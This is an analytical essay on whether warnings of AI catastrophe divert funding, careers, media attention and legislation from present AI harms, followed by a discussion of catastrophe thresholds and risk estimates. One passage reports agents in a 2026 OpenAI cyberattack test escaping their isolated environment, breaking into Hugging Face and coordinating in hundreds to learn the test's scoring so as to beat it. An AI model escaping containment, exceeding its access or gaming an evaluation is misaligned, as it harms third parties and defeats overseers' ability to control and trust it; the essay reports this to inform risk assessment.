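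It therefore matters whether the harms of AI compete for attention as one issue or as several. Between 1961 and 2010, when the main news programme on Swedish public television covered one environmental problem heavily, it also tended to cover others more. By contrast, in the four months after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government, which people also blamed. The different lengths of time may explain some of the contrast. An editor has a fixed amount of space for a story over a few months, but a newsroom can hire more reporters over decades for a subject that viewers care about. If AI is similar, warnings of extinction could displace other AI stories for a week but increase coverage of them over ten years.

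Legislatures can also expand their agendas after a shock, within limits. A parliament that sets up a committee on AI creates time for hearings on both bias and catastrophe, but the committee still has to choose which to hold first.

### What happened after the warnings of 2023

Public interest in the risk of human extinction from AI rose quickly in the spring of 2023. Later that year, Erich Grunewald looked in five places for signs that interest in AI's present harms had then fallen. Swoboda and colleagues used his data against the distraction argument. Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to the people who fear extinction than to those who focus on present harms.

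Grunewald first considered policy, listing President Biden's executive order and seven subjects on which members of Congress had introduced bipartisan bills between June and November, including workers' rights, deepfakes and interference in elections. This shows that present harms remained on the agenda, although introducing a bill takes far less of Congress's time than passing one. At the British AI Safety Summit, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, which Grunewald accepted as some evidence of crowding out.

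Grunewald then used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected Google searches for 14 topics, campaigners and organisations, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in existential risk was associated with more searches for the linguist Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and with fewer for "copyright" and "AI ethics". He named copyright as the possible exception to his conclusion, but thought the term too broad to mean much. The fall for "AI ethics" was smaller, at about 0.1 standard deviations, but chance would not easily explain it either. He assumed that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, though he admitted this was unlikely to be true.

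His third measure was how many Twitter followers prominent critics had. They gained followers faster during and after the burst of publicity about extinction, and the counts for Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, jumped suddenly. But some of these critics were attacking the talk of extinction, so new followers may have been interested in that dispute rather than in news about biased software.

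Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations to three organisations that work on present harms. In August 2023, for example, Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $0.57 million over five years in 2021. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for such work. But foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect their views before the warnings. Grunewald concluded only that the worst and most immediate damage to fundraising had not happened.

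His last comparison was with environmentalism, where people could complain, and some environmentalists do, that fear of distant climate disaster distracts from air pollution and the loss of wildlife. He found the history ambiguous. Rich countries took up climate change after they had brought air pollution under some control, but pollution might have fallen faster if they had not taken it up. *Paving the way or crowding out?* (Boscarino 2015) provides a better test. It studied eight national environmental groups in the United States, using archived copies of their websites from 1998 to 2013, financial statements and interviews. Boscarino expected the groups to list fewer issues once they made climate change a priority, but they tended to list more. However, adding an issue to a website takes little effort, and climate change took up a significant share of the groups' money, so they may have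 done less about each of the other issues.

Grunewald considered each kind of evidence weak but thought that together they gave some reason to doubt the distraction argument. They are less convincing as a set, however, because they share a weakness. ChatGPT had just made almost every AI subject more popular, so interest in present harms could have risen in 2023 but by less than it would have without the talk of extinction. Grunewald recognised this possibility in his search data, and it applies equally to the data on followers, grants and bills.

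### Which harms hold people's attention

More recent search data suggest that extinction never held the public's attention for long. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked worldwide Google searches up to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" rose when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but remained very low and hardly changed during the British summit. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero for years, also rose that month, as did searches for "AI extinction", though less. In that month, at least, news about a present harm seems to have increased interest in catastrophe.

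News coverage does not seem to neglect present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news articles on AI risks with the academic papers in the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of such risks. Journalists gave more weight than academics to tangible harms, such as misinformation and damage to the economy and environment. Deliberate misuse ranked second among the risks in the news and third in the academic papers. The comparison does not show what journalists would have covered if nobody had warned of extinction. Testing that would require counting stories about present harms and stories about extinction in the same newspapers before and after a burst of warnings.

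The public also ranked the use of AI below many other problems, including war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, in a June 2025 survey by Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Two years of warnings about extinction had evidently not stopped people from caring about those other problems, though the survey did not measure what governments or donors had stopped doing.

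Trippenbach and colleagues then made people choose between AI's harms, which the ratings in the Zurich experiments did not require. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

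Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last. The researchers state in their summary that it was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction attracted modest support, mostly from the oldest respondents and from Trump voters. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence could pull down its average, as happened with mental health. The scores are also relative, so a low one does not mean people dismiss the danger. In polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

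If the public finds extinction the least compelling of these subjects, it is unlikely to be drawing public attention away from the others. It could still do so among a small number of officials and donors who find it more compelling than most people do. Trippenbach and colleagues want rules against catastrophic AI risk, and they advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, then use the resulting support to push for safety tests, independent audits and liability laws that would also cover catastrophe. Campaigners who followed this advice would be using public concern about present harms to reduce catastrophic risk, which is almost the reverse of what critics feared. But the researchers concede that legislators might respond only with something as narrow as parental controls for chatbots.

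## Evidence on money, talent and law

If concern about AI catastrophe diverts anything from other problems, the effect should be easiest to find in budgets, careers and legislation. People can worry about two problems at once, but a dollar given to one can't also go to the other. Measuring diversion means comparing what another problem got with what it would have got otherwise, rather than with what it got the year before.

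Suppose a foundation spends $50 million on malaria and $10 million on AI risk, and a year later spends $60 million and $40 million. Spending on both has risen, but if the foundation would have spent $80 million on malaria had nobody persuaded it to worry about AI, that worry has diverted $20 million from malaria. Suppose instead that the foundation's investments collapse and it cuts its malaria budget from $50 million to $30 million, as it would have done even if it had never heard of AI. The malaria budget has fallen by $20 million, but none of that money was diverted by concern about AI.

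No record shows what a foundation would have budgeted in other circumstances, so the best evidence is often its own explanation of a cut, particularly when that explanation is awkward for it. Spending totals are less useful, and early ones can be badly wrong. In *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, Jacco added up grants from funders associated with effective altruism and at first concluded that AI was displacing funding for global health. The data included grants from GiveWell, a nonprofit that finds cost-effective health programmes and directs donations to them. Jacco had GiveWell's grants only up to the end of June 2025 and doubled them to estimate the full year. A reader replied that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, about $155 million more than the estimate. Another found that a database of grants on catastrophic risks might lack half the year's spending. Jacco then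 withdrew some of the conclusions. GiveWell's final figure for 2025 was $418 million, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

### A funder that pays for both

The most likely case of diverted money is at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its largest funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving uses one budget to fund research on AI risk and, through GiveWell, mosquito nets and vitamin supplements. Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* describes plans that assumed longtermist work would eventually receive 30 to 50 percent of the organization's funding.

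The table shows what the organisation committed to GiveWell's recommendations and to AI safety, which here covers technical research, security and training people for the field.

| Year | GiveWell's recommendations | AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $300 million | – |
| 2022 | $350 million | – |
| 2023 | $100 million | – |
| 2024 | $100 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $100 million | $351 million |
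| 2026 | $1 billion | on track for over $1 billion |

The 2023 drop matters most for the distraction argument. Berger and Oehlsen (2023), in *Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations for the Next Few Years*, gave several reasons for it. The organisation's assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021. That fall, "growth in our giving opportunities to combat global catastrophic risks" and world events had led it to reconsider how to divide money between those risks and global health. It had also found other ways to help poor people, such as work on air quality in South Asia, that looked better than the last few grants on GiveWell's list. Two years later, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) again listed "shifting allocations in our portfolio" among the causes.

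The funder has said that catastrophic risks were part of the reason, but not how large a part. If GiveWell had continued to get $350 million a year, it would have received $1,050 million over three years instead of $300 million. If its grants had shrunk by a third, in line with the funder's assets, it would have received $700 million. The remaining $400 million is an estimate of how much was cut for reasons other than the fall in assets, and it is probably too high. Berger and Oehlsen expected a fall in assets to affect GiveWell's grants more than others. Other donors already covered GiveWell's best programmes, so the funder's money paid for programmes near the borderline, which a small rise in standards would rule out. Some of the $400 million also went to other work on health and poverty rather than to AI.

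The answer also depends on the starting year. The organisation gave about $100 million to GiveWell's recommendations in 2020, so the 2023 decision could be seen as reversing two years of growth. One could instead start from the $500 million that it had tentatively planned for 2022. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* attributes the reduction from that plan to a fall in the stock market, in which case the reduction did not divert money to other problems.

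Even a small diversion would have mattered, because GiveWell estimated that its top charities could prevent a death for around $5,000. At that price, moving $50 million elsewhere would mean about 10,000 more deaths unless other donors replaced the money. GiveWell said it would need strong growth in donations to replace lost funding. In April 2023 it projected $421 million from other donors for 2024, but it raised $307 million.

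### The money came back

In July 2026 the organisation raised its commitment to GiveWell for that year from $175 million to $1 billion. That brings the total for 2023 to 2026 to $1.3 billion, an average of $325 million a year, not far below the 2022 level. But the delay still did harm, because mosquito nets delivered in 2026 can't help children who died of malaria in 2024.

The organisation's limit on what it would pay in health grants for each extra year of healthy life followed the same course. It fell from about $90 in mid-2022 to about $50 in 2023, then rose to $100 in 2026. If AI grants were now depriving the health budget of money, one would expect the limit to be falling.

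Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the increase mainly by the prospect of more future donations, and secondarily by AI. If advanced AI makes the world much richer, poor countries will need less aid later, so a donor with a fixed sum for global health should spend it sooner. The belief that powerful AI is coming therefore increased 2026 spending on vaccines and nets, although the money came out of later health budgets.

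The AI boom may also increase total giving. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) predicts that it will bring a surge of new philanthropy. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, Moore (2026) notes that many of the people about to become wealthy already belong to the effective giving movement. One example he gives is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who while a student pledged to give away a tenth of his income. If these donors pay for more malaria nets, the cause will be AI companies' profits, so the donations will not be evidence that fear of AI helps global health.

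Spending on AI safety has grown even faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $352 million of commitments in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. In the short run, perhaps not much of this would have gone to health instead. The main limit on the AI and biosecurity programme is staff time, and in December 2025 the organisation doubted that GiveWell could spend even $175 million within the year. But its main donors intend to give away nearly all their wealth in their lifetimes, so money they spend on AI will not be available later for other causes, such as mosquito nets. In a letter, the chief executive admits to "some zero-sum budget decisions" but adds that nearly every fund had a higher budget in 2026.

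Most of the shift seems to have happened at Coefficient Giving. Moore estimates that the effective giving movement moved about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025, and that the share for catastrophic risks rose from roughly 20 percent to 30 percent. Excluding Coefficient Giving, that share fell from about 20 percent to 10 percent, while the share for global health rose from 60 percent to 70 percent. The figures are rough, and 2025 was an unusual year because cuts in government aid may have prompted people to give more to GiveWell.

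Spending on AI risk might also displace spending on other catastrophic risks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker, recommended about $34 million of grants in 2025, including about $29 million (86 percent) for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. One of Jacco's readers pointed out that several organisations working on other global catastrophes had shrunk. But Jacco quickly checked Open Philanthropy's grants and found that funding for AI had risen, while funding for the other risks was about the same as in the previous five years. Coefficient Giving's grants for biosecurity rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

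Grant totals do not show all of the harm to global health. In a 2025 update on its programme for effective giving and careers, Open Philanthropy said that the movement's turn towards catastrophic risks had left some people who work on global health feeling undervalued. The programme's staff had about $3.5 million a year for new projects, and knew of more than $10 million worth that they wanted to fund but could not. The programme's budget has since risen from about $10 million to $30 million a year, so the shortage may have eased.

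### Money for work on present AI harms

Work on biased software or surveillance depends largely on other donors. Grunewald's review of grants by the Ford and MacArthur foundations found no sign of a cut in 2023. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to make AI serve the public.

That is about $100 million a year, still far less than Coefficient Giving spends on AI safety. Some funders in this field are much smaller. The European AI & Society Fund, which supports public-interest groups, distributed €2.4 million of new funding in 2025 and received a record 325 proposals, according to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*. That funding was less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety that year.

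This imbalance is a fair reason to complain about priorities, but like the sums in AlgorithmWatch's paper, it isn't evidence of diversion. It would be evidence if Ford or MacArthur had moved money to catastrophic risk. Tuna and Moskovitz's other large causes are global health and farm animal welfare, not biased software.

### Careers

The clearest diversion of effort is at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but continued to research careers in other fields. In April 2025 it decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, because it thought AGI might arrive within a decade. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) says it will do "little to no investigation" of careers outside AI, and that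 these areas "will be more neglected" as a result.

Few organisations describe the harm to other causes so plainly. According to the announcement, writing an article on another subject leaves less time to write about AI, while adding another job to the website's job board takes little effort. So 80,000 Hours stopped planning new articles on subjects unrelated to AI but left the old ones online, and it kept listing other jobs, though it raised its standard for including them.

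The loss may still be modest. Other advisers, such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers, cover some of the same topics, and Open Philanthropy has paid Probably Good to help people find careers outside catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours also kept its work on biosecurity where that overlaps with AI. It published no estimate of how many readers would have chosen to work on problems such as nuclear security if it had kept writing about them.

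Critics also suspect that AI safety recruits people who would otherwise have studied present harms. Bristow and colleagues record the critics' complaint that AI safety has been more effective at recruiting college students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. The field has grown. For example, ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers, began with a cohort of five and now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year. It reports that over 80 percent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security.

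The effect on other fields depends on what these recruits would have done instead. Students started the programme to prepare software engineers for this work, and a software engineer's usual alternative is a job in the technology industry. Coefficient Giving says that it competes for staff with AI companies, where some of its candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. If most recruits would otherwise have taken such jobs, neither malaria research nor the study of biased software has lost many people. Some surely would have studied bias, though, and a survey of the programme's rejected applicants would help to show how many.

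### Two safety institutes

When Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government said the institute would examine everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to a complete loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced it would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

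Critics could reasonably cite this as a case in which a government stopped work on a present harm to concentrate on larger dangers. But on the same day, the government gave the institute a new team to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse, a harm that many people have already suffered. One would not expect officials who cared only about catastrophe to add this work.

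Britain created the institute because ministers were worried about the most advanced AI systems. Without that worry, there would probably have been no institute, and so no work on bias there to stop. The study of bias has lost a possible home in government since 2024, but it may be no worse off than if Britain had never worried about catastrophe. To show diversion, someone would need to find staff or money that the institute had taken from other bodies working on discrimination, such as the equality regulator.

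The US government turned against both AI safety and work on AI bias. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In its AI plan the following month, the White House told the centre's parent agency to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The administration did this because it objected to those subjects on political grounds, and it also disliked the word "safety". Work on bias would probably have lost official support even if nobody had warned of extinction.

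### Which laws passed

The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds of harm. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to begin at the same time, but the EU has postponed them to 2027 and 2028.

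The Commission proposed delaying the rules against biased software mainly because European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply. The rules closest to catastrophic risk, which cover general-purpose models, arrived on time. They did not depend on those standards, because outside experts had drafted a separate code of practice for them by July 2025. The difference in timing is therefore not clear evidence of diversion. Industry also pressed for delay, and in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause on both sets of rules, so they evidently did not see rules on future dangers as a harmless alternative to rules on present products.

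The two sets of rules also don't divide neatly between present and future harms. All providers of general-purpose models have duties on copyright and documentation, and only providers of the most capable models have extra duties on large-scale risks. The first part of the Act to take effect, in February 2025, banned practices such as social scoring and the use of AI to read workers' emotions. Officials who spent months on the code of practice might otherwise have sped up the standards, but establishing that would require records of how they used their time.

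California has also legislated on both. In September 2025 Governor Newsom signed a law that makes developers of the most advanced models publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. Two weeks later he vetoed a bill to restrict employers' use of automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers. He objected that the bill would burden businesses that used even harmless tools, not that catastrophe mattered more, and in 2026 the state did limit dismissals decided by AI alone. The 2025 decisions therefore support the distraction argument less than they first appeared to.

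California also has legislation on AI auditing. Both this and the frontier-model law are aimed at oversight of developers, but the number of laws is a poor measure of protection. The frontier-model law mostly requires companies to disclose information, whereas the limit on dismissals restricts what an employer may do to a worker. Congress legislated first on a present harm, with the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

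### The cases compared

The label in each row applies the test of what the other problem would have got otherwise.

| Case | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's lower support for GiveWell, 2023 to 2025 | Diversion, in part | The funder named catastrophic risks among its reasons, but its assets had also fallen by a third |
| Coefficient Giving's spending in 2026 | Undetermined | Health and AI budgets both rose, but they draw on one fortune that the donors mean to spend |
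| Grants for work on present AI harms | Addition, probably | Mostly different donors pay for it, and they have announced new money |
| 80,000 Hours' move to AGI | Diversion | It stopped researching other careers and said that they would be more neglected |
| Training of AI safety researchers | Undetermined | Many recruits might otherwise have worked in the technology industry |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Undetermined | It dropped bias, but might not have existed without concern about advanced AI |
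| The American institute | Undetermined, diversion unlikely | The administration opposed work on bias for political reasons |
| The EU's delay for high-risk systems | Undetermined, diversion unlikely | Late standards and pressure from industry explain most of it |
| California's AI laws | Addition, probably | The limit on dismissals followed the frontier-model law, and the earlier veto had other grounds |

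## What harm on the scale of weapons of mass destruction means, and how likely it is

Whether these shifts of money, careers and law were worthwhile depends on how much harm they could prevent, and people who warn of an AI catastrophe mean very different amounts of harm. Under California's law on advanced AI models, an incident that seriously injures 51 people can count as a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley (2023), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set their threshold at five billion deaths. Each definition may suit its own purpose, but a probability estimated for one does not apply to the other.

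### From fifty people to five billion

In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to distinguish them from ordinary arms. The definition, quoted in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), lists atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons "comparable in destructive effect" to these. Franklin Lindsay, an American adviser, proposed defining them by scale alone. According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, he wanted to include any invention that could do as much damage as a natural disaster such as a plague or an earthquake.

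Lindsay's version would fit AI better. The commission's wording covers only weapons, so it might include an AI system that an army built to wreck power grids, but not a commercial system that killed as many people by accident. Defenders of the proportionality argument care mostly about the number of deaths, not the legal category, but the commission's list doesn't set one. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed roughly 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945, while the sarin attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed fewer than 20.

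American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction much more broadly. The U.S. Code's *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2012) sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers any weapon involving a biological agent and any "destructive device", which includes bombs and grenades, and it also punishes threats to use one. Prosecutors charged Dzhokhar Tsarnaev with this crime after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people. By this definition, a chatbot that explained how to make a pipe bomb would be helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction, so the definition is too broad to use in setting a national budget.

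California and New York use casualties and property damage instead. California's law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in a single incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds. New York first chose 100 people, but its legislators later adopted California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026).

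Because both laws count property damage, an incident that hurts nobody can qualify. The NotPetya malware of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, according to a US government estimate. That is ten times the threshold, yet the malware caused no known mass loss of life. Low thresholds make sense in laws that mostly require companies to disclose information, because disclosure is fairly cheap and officials would rather hear about a danger while it is still small.

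Forecasters usually ask about far larger events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 830 million people today. It last asked in the spring of 2026, according to *Bloomberg*, insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

| Definition | Smallest event that counts | Deaths |
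|---|---|---|
| American criminal statute | Use of a listed weapon, or a threat to use one | None needed |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None needed |
| United Nations, 1948 | An effect comparable to that of the listed weapons | No number, but about 100,000 at Hiroshima |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The death of a tenth of humanity | 830 million |
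| Shulman and Thornley | The death of most of humanity | 5 billion |
| Extinction | The death of everyone | 8.3 billion |

Shulman and Thornley's threshold of five billion deaths is eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the state laws' threshold of 50 casualties. Seven of the eight lie between the state laws and the forecasters' question. The forecasters' threshold is much closer to Shulman and Thornley's, which is only six times as high.

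Suppose an adviser tells a finance minister that there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next decade, meaning an incident that kills just over 50 people. The expected loss is about five deaths. If the minister instead uses Shulman and Thornley's definition of "catastrophe" and multiplies the same 10 percent by five billion deaths, the expected loss becomes 500 million. This mistake is easy to make when two documents both use the term "catastrophic risk" and the reader doesn't have both definitions at hand.

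The definitions are also nested. An event that kills five billion people has killed more than 50, so reaching the higher threshold can't be more probable than reaching the lower one. Two people who give very different probabilities of "AI catastrophe" may therefore agree completely, if one is thinking of a bad cyberattack and the other of the end of humanity.

### Two routes to the harm

AI could contribute to harm on this scale by helping people make or use existing kinds of weapons, such as pathogens or nerve agents. AI systems could also cause the harm themselves by acting in ways that nobody intended or can stop. California's law covers both by listing expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that evade their developer's control, and models that carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal closely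 directed an AI system in a cyberattack on hospitals, the attack might fall outside all three categories, even if many patients died.

The routes call for different evidence. To show that AI helps people make weapons, an investigator has to compare what they achieve with AI to what they would have achieved with a search engine and a library. The California and New York laws reflect this by excluding information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. When AI systems act on their own, there is no person whose results can be compared, so an investigator needs to know whether the systems would do something dangerous and whether their operators would notice in time.

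The routes also call for different remedies. Vaccines, or checks on who orders synthetic DNA, would protect people from a terrorist who used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, and would be useful even if AI turned out not to help terrorists much. They would do little about an AI system that disrupted the electricity supply. The Noema example of a flawed AI system inside an automated nuclear force combines the routes, since the weapon already exists but no person decides to use it.

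### Whether AI helps people make weapons

The best direct test of the first route was reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks like those involved in producing a virus. Some could use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, while the others had only the internet. Only 5.2 percent of those with language models completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without.

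Until then, most of the evidence had come from written tests. Language models outscored experts on questions about laboratory methods, but a person with good instructions may still contaminate a sample. Earlier studies of hands-on work either had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. The researchers in this trial also registered their plans beforehand and had independent judges assess the results.

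However, the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other. With numbers this small, a rough calculation can't rule out that language models double a novice's chance of success, or halve it. The participants with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a virologist's skills, but only weak evidence that they gave no help at all.

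Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with the models of 2026. Skilled groups may also be a greater worry than novices. Aum Shinrikyo, the group behind the Tokyo attack, had trained chemists and plenty of money. A tool that doesn't help a beginner might still save such a group months of work.

In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and risks, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". But it judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. These findings are compatible with the trial, because a model may help a skilled team do known things faster but not help it invent a new weapon, and may not help a beginner with either.

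The developers' findings on cyberattacks are more alarming. In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the company's first model to reach the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI restricted the model's full abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests. The classification is evidence of what the model can do, but it doesn't show how many people an attacker would kill with it. Destructive cyberattacks have so far caused large financial losses but few deaths. An attack that shut down hospitals or water treatment for weeks could be much deadlier, though the attacker would have to keep the systems down while engineers tried to restore them.

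The developers choose these thresholds, run most of the tests for them and decide whether a model has crossed them. A company may gain from calling its model powerful or from finding that the model needs no further restrictions. Both kinds of finding would be easier to trust if outside evaluators could repeat the tests.

### Whether AI systems cause harm themselves

Until 2026, people who feared losing control of AI had to rely mostly on theory and staged experiments. That July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) could perform cyberattacks. Without the knowledge of the researchers running the test, the agents got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

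METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the attack at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The investigators found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could beat it.

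Nobody died in the breach, and there is no sign that the agents were trying to hurt anyone. It didn't come near the casualty threshold in California's law, let alone the effect of an atomic bomb. But it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the idea that hundreds of AI agents could cooperate in an attack nobody had ordered.

Several more things would have to happen for an incident like this to cause mass deaths. The agents would need access to something that can kill many people, such as a weapon or a vital service. They would also need to pursue a goal that conflicted with human safety, and to keep going after people noticed. The breach should raise anyone's estimate of the chance that agents can escape a test and act together, but it is much weaker evidence about the later steps. It should also be discounted somewhat because OpenAI had assigned the agents to attack computer systems, so hacking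 was part of the test even though the target was not. And a harmless failure can make a later disaster less likely if it leads companies to improve their security, as investigating near misses has made aviation safer.

### What forecasters and researchers estimate

The most careful comparison of probabilities is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. It included 80 experts, some of them AI specialists, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made estimates, debated them in teams, and then revised them, but months of debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 2.1 percent chance that AI would cause one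 by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave 12 percent.

AI researchers give higher estimates, but usually in answer to a different question. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed them since 2016, published its fourth round in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. When asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median of 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and a mean of 18 percent.

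This question has no deadline and covers outcomes in which nobody dies. These could include a world in which everyone lives comfortably but AI systems make all the important decisions. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their answers were 21 months old when published and can't reflect anything that happened in 2026. The survey group thinks its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the journals and conferences it used.

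The low response rate could matter more, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. If the 90 percent who did not reply would have given 5 percent on average, the true mean would be about 6 percent instead of 18.

People inside the industry often give still higher figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. Its summary says "this decade", which would leave about four years instead of ten. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who gives a figure of at least 10 percent and calls it "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compares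 the chance to a coin toss.

Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of video interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned about loss of control. As SMARTmania notes, Palisade admits that the sample is not representative, since it approached people through its own contacts and safety team members are overrepresented. The interviewees know the systems well, so their opinions are still worth hearing, but an average of those opinions would mean very little.

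| Who and when | Question | Central estimate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% (median) | AI specialists' median was nearly six times higher |
| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 12% (median) | See above |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% (median) | AI specialists' median was about eight times higher |
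| AI specialists, 2022 | The same | 3% (median) | See above |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar permanent loss of power, no date | 10% (median), 18% (mean) | 49% gave less than 10%, and 26% gave at least 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction within the next decade | Above 10% | One person |
| Nanda and Irving, 2026 | Extinction | At least 10%, and about 50% | Two people from an unrepresentative series |

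The table shows that the famous "10 percent" means little unless we know what question was asked. A 10 percent chance of extinction within ten years is far more frightening than a 10 percent chance, at any time, of either extinction or a lasting loss of power. Wording can change answers even when the questions seem alike. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but an even chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2098.

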